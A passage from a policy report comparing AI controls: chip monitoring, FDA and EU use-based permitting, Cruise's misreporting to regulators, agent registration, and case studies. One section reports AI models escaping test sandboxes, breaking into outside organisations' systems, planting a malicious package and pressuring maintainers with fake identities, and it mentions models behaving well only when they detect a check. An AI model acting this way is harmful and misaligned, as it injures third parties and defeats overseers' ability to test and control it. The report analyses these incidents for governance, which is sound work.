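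Researchers have tested a simple version of location verification on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers, which are small sums for a company of Nvidia's size. They warn that owners could manipulate the timing or take over one of the servers. The method also can't track chips in crates or warehouses, where much of the alleged diversion happens. But if a chip never reports from its declared address, BIS at least knows where to send an inspector.

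### Monitoring inside the chip

The most ambitious proposals would have chips record their own work. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a scheme with three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a short digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
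3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check that their fingerprints match the record, repeating small parts of the training to make sure that the record is genuine.

A large training run uses so many chips for so long that each chip needs to store a fingerprint only rarely. Under this scheme, inspectors could learn what data and methods the developer had used, which a count of operations would not show. The scheme also needs a reliable register of chips, since a developer could do a secret run on chips that inspectors don't know about.

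Other designs only count operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends using counters that chips already have for domestic rules, where cloud companies have reason to cooperate. For treaties between rivals, it recommends a separate "guarantee processor", sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, that checks everything going in and out. The *Fingerprinting* paper proposes instead recording a whole cluster's traffic from outside the chips, so that neither country has to trust the other's processors.

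None of these proposals solves the problem the IAEA had in Iraq. *Fingerprinting* does not cover undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring works only as well as its coverage of the world's chips, although it predicts that many violators will prefer monitored clusters because those have most of the compute. *How to Catch a GPU* excludes consumer graphics chips and assesses only the technical feasibility of each mechanism. The political question of whether China and the United States would accept each other's monitoring hardware in their data centres is probably harder than the technical one.

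### The defence bill

Congress may soon make some of this compulsory. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three chip bills. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and Shepardson and Freifeld report that the House could vote on this one as soon as that week.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress power over exports of advanced chips; ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months |
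| Chip Security Act | Require businesses to track their chips, to combat smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China |

The defence bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips, which would give the November rule a firmer legal basis. The sponsors softened the MATCH Act during negotiations. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had already condemned the three measures in July.

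The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises that version, though Rehman admits to having no legal training. The version approved in March lists several security mechanisms that the Commerce Department could choose from, and the department would have had up to a year to require the ones it chose. One of them is "periodic" on-site audits, which do not have to be random. Rehman's objection to this is a good one, because an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

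The MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking machines, may matter most in the long run. These machines are far easier to track than chips because they are much larger and only a few companies can build or repair them. Restricting them would also limit Huawei's output, which can't be done by counting Nvidia's chips.

### What a meter can't show

Even if every chip had a perfect meter, a regulator could not tell from the readings what the computation was for. A data centre that reported 10²⁶ operations in 100 days might have trained a frontier model, or it might have used a model like DeepSeek-V3 to produce about 1.4 trillion answers of 1,000 tokens each, most of them about everyday tasks such as homework and spreadsheets. The regulator could distinguish training from answering questions by looking at how the chips communicated, but this would not show whether a model predicts protein folding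 or helps design pathogens.

Chip controls are good at identifying who could train or run a very large system. They would have identified Corwen, the fictional developer that the FRONTIER Act did not require any outsider to inspect.

Compute thresholds miss harm that needs little computing. One server with eight H200s has enough memory to run DeepSeek-V3, and a register of large clusters would not include that server. Someone who removed the safeguards from an open-weight model and used it to attack hospitals would stay far below all the thresholds above.

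False alarms are also common, because the November rule applies the same threshold to every company with a Chinese parent. A Shanghai hospital group that wants to rent 1,000 chips in Malaysia to read X-rays would face the same licensing requirement as a laboratory that designs weapons. To tell them apart, BIS would have to look at how each customer uses the chips.

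## Permitting particular uses

A rule on use would separate the Shanghai hospital group from the weapons laboratory, because officials would first ask what each wanted the AI for. American medical-device law already works this way. The same image-recognition software is a medical device if its maker sells it for finding tumours, but not if its maker sells it for sorting holiday photographs. AgencyIQ's *What does the advent of generative AI mean for the FDA* explains that FDA regulation typically depends on a product's intended use, meaning what it is for and who will use it.

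### How a medical device gets permission

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes bandages, and companies can sell most class I devices without prior review. Class II covers moderate risks and includes most AI software, while class III includes pacemakers. AI devices have reached the market by three routes. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the number for each as of September 2026.

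| Route | When it applies | AI devices |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale | 1,553 |
| De Novo | The device is new in kind, with low or moderate risk | 40 |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk, and the maker must supply clinical evidence that it is safe and effective | 21 |

The FDA's list of authorized AI medical devices has 1,614 entries, 1,230 of them for radiology. The FDA cautions that the list isn't comprehensive, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*. None of the listed devices uses generative AI, which produces text or images.

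To get 510(k) clearance, a company compares its device with an older one, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety question. The company often needs no new clinical trial. The FDA may have cleared the predicate the same way, so a product can reach the market several comparisons removed from any device tested on patients. DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal surfaces, got clearance this way in 2005. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide, because roughly one in eight needed replacing within five years. Similarity may be an even weaker guide for AI, since two programs with the same purpose but trained on different scans can fail on different patients.

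AI software also changes after it goes on sale. A device maker normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily have that effect. The FDA therefore lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one, and what could go wrong. The company can then make those changes without seeking a new clearance. Suppose a program detects strokes on images from three brands of scanner. A plan could let the maker retrain it for a fourth brand, provided it still finds at least 90 per cent of strokes in a fixed set of test images. The plan couldn't let the maker turn it into a program that recommends treatment, because that would be a different use.

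The FDA authorised the first of these plans in 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit power to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The plans partly address Ball and Ramakrishnan's problem of defining a "new model", because the developer and the agency agree beforehand which changes need another review. But they depend on the developer predicting the changes, which a company that builds on somebody else's general-purpose model often can't do, since the supplier may update the model at any time.

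### Clinical evidence and recalls

Many authorised AI medical devices have little published evidence. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43 per cent. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial.

The FDA may have seen evidence that was never published. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023) acknowledges that most of the public summaries come from the applicants and leave out most of a submission, which often runs to thousands of pages. But a hospital choosing between two products can't read the full submissions.

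Recalls suggest that the missing evidence matters. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. A recall may mean only a software correction, so these figures don't measure how many patients were hurt, but they do show that companies and hospitals are left to discover many problems after the FDA has authorised a device.

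### Off-label use

As with drugs, doctors may use an authorised device for something outside its label, so a radiologist could run a program cleared for adults on a child's scan. Congress has barred the FDA from interfering with this kind of medical judgement, though the maker generally may not promote such uses. The permission therefore restricts the seller much more than the user. Malpractice law and the medical board govern the user's conduct.

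People normally use general-purpose models for purposes that no label covers. A user can ask a chatbot about chest pain without adapting it or ignoring its instructions. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it let users connect their medical records but stated that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Users may still use it for either. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models reported using one for mental health. At an FDA advisory meeting, a researcher warned that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The FDA does not currently oversee these chatbots.

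Companies that make medical tools also have a reason to stay outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises them, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on sale were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work. A firm that openly claims to diagnose disease needs a use permit, but a chatbot that does much the same when asked does not.

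*Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine* argues that a provider seeking permission for a medical language model can't estimate its hazards from its intended use alone, and must also examine the trade-offs made in fine-tuning.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026), published on 18 August, proposes judging risk on two scales, one for how far the software directs or takes action and the other for how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. A program that prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat by itself would rank below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA also suggests that a specific instruction may still count as an instruction even if the software adds "talk to your doctor". This is sensible, and it would weaken the usual disclaimer. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled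 Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes how developers might test such devices the way medical schools test students, with an examination of core skills followed by confirmation in realistic practice.

The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) points out that the FDA's device centre has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* isn't policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

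RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals are campaigning for technology companies to be held accountable for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate the tools. Their argument is reasonable, but a device maker that rents its model from a frontier developer may know little more about it than the hospital does. The FDA would still hold the device maker responsible for the finished product. It suggests that frontier developers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model, which several device makers could then cite in their applications. A developer with no medical product of its own would have little reason to disclose information that reflects badly on its model.

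### High-risk uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea across many industries. Its high-risk list covers uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, is also high-risk. A tool that does only a narrow clerical or preparatory task is exempt, unless it profiles people.

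The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work.

| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks; check the quality of training data; write technical documentation and instructions; confirm that the system meets the rules; register it | Tell workers about systems used on them; in some cases, assess the effect on people's rights |
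| During use | Monitor performance; correct faults; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Follow the instructions; give a competent person the power to intervene; keep logs for at least six months; report problems |

Public bodies have to assess the effect on people's rights, and so do companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system therefore relies on its supplier's declaration, and the supplier faces a fine if an authority later finds that it was false.

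The Act deals with off-label use more directly than American device law does. A company that repurposes an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A recruitment agency that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants would probably have to document the system and check the relevant data. It couldn't do this properly, because it has never seen the chatbot's training data. The agency might also go unnoticed, because an inspector can't see from outside that a recruiter is pasting CVs into a chat window.

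None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, because technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready.

| AI system | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

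### California's driverless cars

California has required permits for one use of AI, autonomous driving, for more than a decade. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing autonomous cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. A company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge them. The company has to show more at each stage, and a regulator can stop it from going further.

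Under the rules in force in 2023, companies testing self-driving cars had to report any collision within ten days. Once a year they also had to report every time the driver took over or the software gave up control. The annual count was a poor measure of safety, because a company could lower it by testing on empty roads or telling its drivers to intervene less. The collision reports were harder to manipulate, since the other party usually knew about the crash.

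On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

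Officials depended on Cruise for much of the evidence. The DMV said the company first showed it video that ended before the dragging, and that it learned of the rest from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole recording over a poor internet connection and had failed to tell officials what it showed. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

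The permit worked well once officials had the facts. It took them three weeks to suspend driverless operation, and they didn't have to prove a crime or decide whether the driving software was acceptable everywhere. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers. Driverless cars are also unusually well suited to this kind of control, because they have number plates, operate in public, and belong to a fleet run by a single company that can recall every car by radio. A tenant-screening tool has none of these features, and a rejected tenant may never learn that a landlord used one.

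### The case for regulating uses

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, argues that model licences and limits on open weights are ineffective because anyone can copy a released model at almost no cost. According to AI-Radar's account of the argument, such rules penalise companies that comply while less scrupulous ones get round them. The article proposes classifying each deployment by risk and scaling its duties to that risk. A general chatbot would need little more than transparency and rules on acceptable use.

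Others make the point with comparisons. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, observes that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but doesn't dictate how hammers are made. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who thinks that the creator of a model, like the maker of a web browser, can't guarantee that people will use it harmlessly. Howard would regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

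The best argument for this position, made by Wang and colleagues, is that harm depends on context. A model that invents a legal case does no harm in a detective novel but a great deal in a court filing. Existing agencies also know their industries and have powers they can use immediately. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the 1996 American health-privacy law, which has governed how AI tools handle patient data even though Congress wrote it before such tools were common. However, HIPAA mostly covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it generally doesn't protect what people tell a consumer chatbot about their symptoms.

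Britain adopted a national policy of regulating how AI is used. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how successive governments left AI to existing regulators and avoided rules on the technology itself. In its 2021 strategy, the government admitted that regulators might contradict each other or overlap. ChatGPT then raised doubts about whether the policy was enough. The government elected in 2024 promised rules for the most powerful models but had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

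Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares AI models to electricity, which is a better comparison than the hammer. Governments regulate both electricity itself and the appliances that use it, because every appliance depends on a safe and stable supply. A fault in a widely used model would similarly affect hospitals, banks and law firms at the same time, and each of their regulators would see only part of it.

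### Texas and Colorado

Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute advocates' claim that rules on use are also the lighter option, drawing on a close reading of Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill meant to prevent discrimination by AI. It would have required developers, distributors and users to write risk plans and impact assessments for systems that affected access to services such as banking, or to opportunities such as jobs. Its definition of a decision included anything with a material effect on that access. Because an algorithm chooses who sees a job advertisement on social media, on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading an employer might have needed an impact assessment for posting one, and conceivably for asking a chatbot to help write the job description.

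Their choice of a small business as the example is careless, because by their own account the bill exempted users that counted as small businesses. The argument still holds if the employer is a chain of 40 hotels. They concede that a court might have refused to read the text so literally, but a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court has ruled, and many would recommend doing the paperwork or avoiding the tool.

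A legislature could fix much of this by covering only systems that make a decision or substantially determine it, though companies would then argue that a human made the final decision. HB 1709 failed, and in June 2025 Texas passed a much narrower law, HB 149, which prohibits certain intentional misuses, including unlawful discrimination, and doesn't require private companies to write impact assessments.

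Colorado did enact a broad law, the 2024 AI Act (SB 24-205), which required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They postponed it to June 2026 instead. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, with support from the US Justice Department, and in May the state replaced the act with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

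The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It keeps requirements to tell people when automated technology is used in an important decision about them, to explain an unfavourable result, and to let them correct wrong data and ask for human review. Meeting these requirements costs less than fully assessing every system, and they help with detection because a rejected applicant learns that software was involved. But they leave much of the work to the applicant, who can't see whether the software treated everyone else the same way. Nobody had to comply with the 2024 version, so it is unknown whether it would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost.

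The examples from the two states support Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that rules on use can burden far more people than rules on a few developers, but they don't show that this is unavoidable. California's driverless-car permits affect few companies because legislators picked one use and described it exactly.

### Flaws that users can't find

Ball and Ramakrishnan's more serious objection is that some dangers form during training, and the people who later use the model can't detect or fix them. Hadfield cites research in which a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code began giving vicious advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting a hitman to someone unhappy with their spouse. A software company that fine-tuned a model for coding would have no reason to test its advice about marriage.

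Rare faults are hard to find even in the right subject. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same model, it makes a dangerous error in one case out of 10,000, and each hospital checks 500 cases before relying on it. The chance that a given hospital sees the error is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

About ten of the 200 hospitals would see the error, nearly all of them once, and each might reasonably blame a bad scan. Together the hospitals have checked 100,000 cases, enough to show a pattern if somebody combined the results. A use rule can require hospitals to report such errors to the device maker or a regulator. Somebody with access to the model would still have to find the cause, and a regulator with power only over hospitals couldn't make the developer look for it.

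Deception is harder still, because a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a check might show no problems in any of the 100,000 cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that it makes little sense to hold users responsible for a model that might blackmail or defraud them.

### People who don't apply

Permit requirements constrain people who want to operate openly. A hospital applies for a permit because it needs insurance, payment and a reputation, none of which matters to a fraudster running an open-weight model on a private computer. The IEEE Spectrum argument about copying therefore also applies to rules on use, since someone who can evade a ban on a model can usually ignore a ban on misusing it.

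a16z's answer is to punish the crime. That works reasonably well for fraud, where there are many offences and the police can catch some offenders in time to discourage the rest. It works badly for a catastrophe, because no prison sentence or damages payment could make up for an epidemic. Governments don't rely on the murder laws alone to prevent bombings. They also restrict explosives.

### Use inside the company

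Most rules on particular uses take effect when a product reaches a customer or a member of the public. California requires permits for driverless cars earlier, at the testing stage, because even a test on a public road endangers other people. The EU's high-risk rules also cover systems that a company builds for itself, so an employer can't avoid them by writing its own hiring software.

Neither approach does much about AI research, the most worrying internal use of a frontier developer's models. Ball and Ramakrishnan grant that a use rule could cover a developer that secretly traded on financial markets with its best model, because trading is regulated whoever does it. But the EU AI Act doesn't list designing the next model as a high-risk use, and it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. A legislature could add internal AI research to such a list, but only a few companies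 do it at the frontier, so the resulting rule would closely resemble the internal-use duties that the FRONTIER Act places on developers.

### Registering AI agents

Rules on use also depend on somebody being able to identify the user. An AI agent can send emails, sign contracts and hire people over several days without supervision. Hadfield imagines an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. It might order stock from one company, rent a warehouse from another and break a product-safety rule. The supplier and the injured customer would naturally sue whoever gave the instruction, but they may have no idea who that is.

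Hadfield proposes a public register that ties each agent to a legally responsible person or company. Similarly, a corporation that operates in an American state already has to register and name somebody who can receive legal papers, so a customer can sue it without tracking down the shareholders. The legislature would decide separately whether the user or the model's developer should pay for harm an agent causes.

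Enforcement would fall partly on the agent's trading partners. A bank or supplier would have to check that an agent was registered before dealing with it, as employers check that a job applicant is legally allowed to work. If the government revoked the registration, legitimate businesses would stop dealing with the agent, and it would lose most of its economic value. Hadfield calls this a form of off-switch, though the software could keep running and deal with anyone who didn't check.

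*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of a system. Other parties could use it to look up information such as the system's incident history. The choice of unit matters because one instruction might start 300 short-lived agents that share the work. A register that required a separate application for each agent would be unusable, but one with a single entry for each user would make it hard to tell which agent had misbehaved. The best compromise may be something like car number plates, where one owner can register several vehicles and each has its own number.

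People could evade the register by using a shell company or paying someone else to register in their place, as they already do with bank accounts. Criminals could also run unregistered agents that never need to sign a contract, such as agents that search computer networks for weaknesses. Hadfield's proposal is better suited to ordinary commerce, where the agent's owner wants to be paid.

A lawfully registered agent could still have a flaw from training. An injured customer would then know whom to sue, but the owner would know no more about the flaw than the customer did. Hadfield also thinks agents may eventually need legal personhood, with their own assets or insurance to pay claims. That could help a supplier collect an unpaid bill, but it could also let an owner put a risky agent on the market with little money behind it, as people have long done with limited companies.

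## Three cases tested against every control

The first case, a registered agent with a hidden flaw, is still mostly hypothetical, but in 2026 models from four American developers broke into the computers of outside organisations during security tests. The second is attacks by people using AI, and British officials saw a marked rise in these in the autumn. The third is specialised biological models, which could make it easier to engineer a pathogen and need far less training compute than frontier language models.

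The facts of these cases come from the sources, but the analysis of what officials would have noticed and could have stopped under each control is the author's. The analysis assumes the strongest form of each control that a government has enacted or someone has seriously proposed, because almost any rule would succeed if legislators could write it after seeing the case.

### Break-ins during security tests

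To find out whether a model could help hackers, developers give it a practice target to attack. They usually switch off the filters that would block such work. The target sits in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have no route to outside systems.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a sandbox and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems. Martin writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means.

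Anthropic's incidents all happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

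The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models. It identified 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainers. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

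Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In October AISI published its own examination of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack on the software project.

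In Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the lower figure may not hold on the real internet.

### The research exemption in the AI Act

The European Commission is considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies. Both companies had earlier handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according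 to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the incidents. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, so it probably doesn't cover a test that reached the real world by mistake.

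The Commission reads its powers more broadly. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks runs from the start of a model's main pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around ideas such as "placing on the market".

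The Commission probably has a better case about how the companies manage risk than about the break-ins themselves, because both companies already sell other models in the EU and careless testing is evidence about their procedures in general. Reporting is also in dispute. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report another escape in May, which involved RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

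### Author's analysis of the test incidents

A practitioner licence would suit Anthropic's configuration error better than it suits misaligned models, because any competent engineer can check whether a computer has an internet connection. A board could require a licensed engineer to sign for that check. Officials would still learn of a botched check only if someone complained, and nobody knew about the January incident for seven months. AISI's staff had connected their models on purpose, so the check would have made no difference in their case.

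Under company supervision, officials would have learned about the incidents late. Anthropic could not have reported in January what it discovered in August, even under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline. California's reporting duty was already in force, but it covers loss of control of a model only if somebody is injured or killed. Rules on frontier developers also would not have applied directly to AISI or to the partner that built Anthropic's tests.

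Approval before release would have come too late, because the incidents happened during the kind of testing that an approval agency relies on. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. An agency's main sanction is keeping a model off the market, which can't prevent harm the model does before it goes on sale.

Under compute rules, officials would have had a list of the developers well in advance but no sign of the break-ins, because a test run uses little inference and looks to a cloud company like any other customer's work. Rules on use would not have covered the incidents either, since the EU's high-risk list doesn't include security testing and no other law in force requires a permit for it.

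### Attacks with open models and resold access

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers combined automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to closed models without the developer's permission.

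The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. AI let them work faster, search more thoroughly and spend less. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change. Much of the software was built for red-teaming, so the same program can be a legitimate tool or part of a crime depending on who runs it and against whom.

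Officials took some time to recognise the rise in attacks. Martin reported on 22 September that nobody had yet observed an increase to match the large number of newly discovered software flaws. Martin reported on 3 November, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts still hadn't seen one. Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise to September.

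Open models have also come closer to the frontier at hacking. In July AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

### Author's analysis of the autumn attacks

Licensing AI engineers would not have affected the attackers. They didn't build the models, and they were already breaking laws with much heavier penalties than those for practising without a licence.

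Supervising companies helps with resold access but not with open models. A developer that runs a closed model can look for attacks in its own traffic and close the accounts behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including cyber operations, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. When an attacker buys access through a reseller, the developer can see what the attacker is doing but not who the attacker is, and a banned reseller can come back with new accounts. A supervisor could require developers to check customers more carefully and to warn one another about resellers. These measures don't apply once attackers have downloaded an open model and run it themselves.

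An approval agency could have measured the open models' hacking ability before the attacks, as AISI did. But GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro come from Chinese companies, which don't need British or American permission to publish weights. Compute controls wouldn't have revealed the attackers, because a single server can run a capable open model.

The law on use already covers every one of these attacks, because breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not the attacker has AI. It also distinguishes criminals from security testers, which a rule on the software can't do. But police usually learn of the crime from the victim, and many attackers are abroad. The NCSC recommends better security, which isn't a control on AI. Requiring it of hospitals and power companies would probably have prevented more of the autumn's attacks than any rule a government could have imposed on AI developers.

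### A biological model under the threshold

Biological models typically learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Researchers use them to design medicines and study disease. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit, released with Nvidia and several universities in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. If each letter counts as a token, the formula for language models gives:

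6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

That is far below 10²⁶, the general threshold in President Biden's revoked 2023 executive order. The order therefore set a second threshold, a thousand times lower at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

| Model | Learned mainly from | Training compute | Compared with the biological line (10²³) | Compared with the general US line (10²⁶) |
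|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22 times | 2.2% |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11 times | 1.1% |
| xTrimoPGLM | Proteins | 6.2 × 10²³ | 6 times | 0.6% |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | About 3 × 10²¹ | 3% | 0.003% |

All four are also below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The evidence that such models are dangerous is still thin. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), a review co-written by Sara Hooker, described the existing studies as at an early stage and often speculative. Biological tools have been hard for amateurs to use, which has limited the danger. RAND, an American research organisation, thinks that AI agents may lower this barrier, but notes that few tests examine whether they can select and run such tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by frontier developers, reports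 that agents can already do some of this at a basic level.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 95 per cent of frontier language models but on only 1.4 per cent of other biological models. Frontier developers rely heavily on filters that run while people use the model, and specialised biological models rarely have these filters.

Evo 2 is one of the exceptions. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. But fine-tuning can undo this kind of filtering. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a 2025 study which found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the missing knowledge. AISI's October 2026 tests on open-weight protein models found filtering effective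 but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it. O'Brien and colleagues had a more encouraging result for language models, which resisted a great deal of fine-tuning.

### Author's analysis of the biological model

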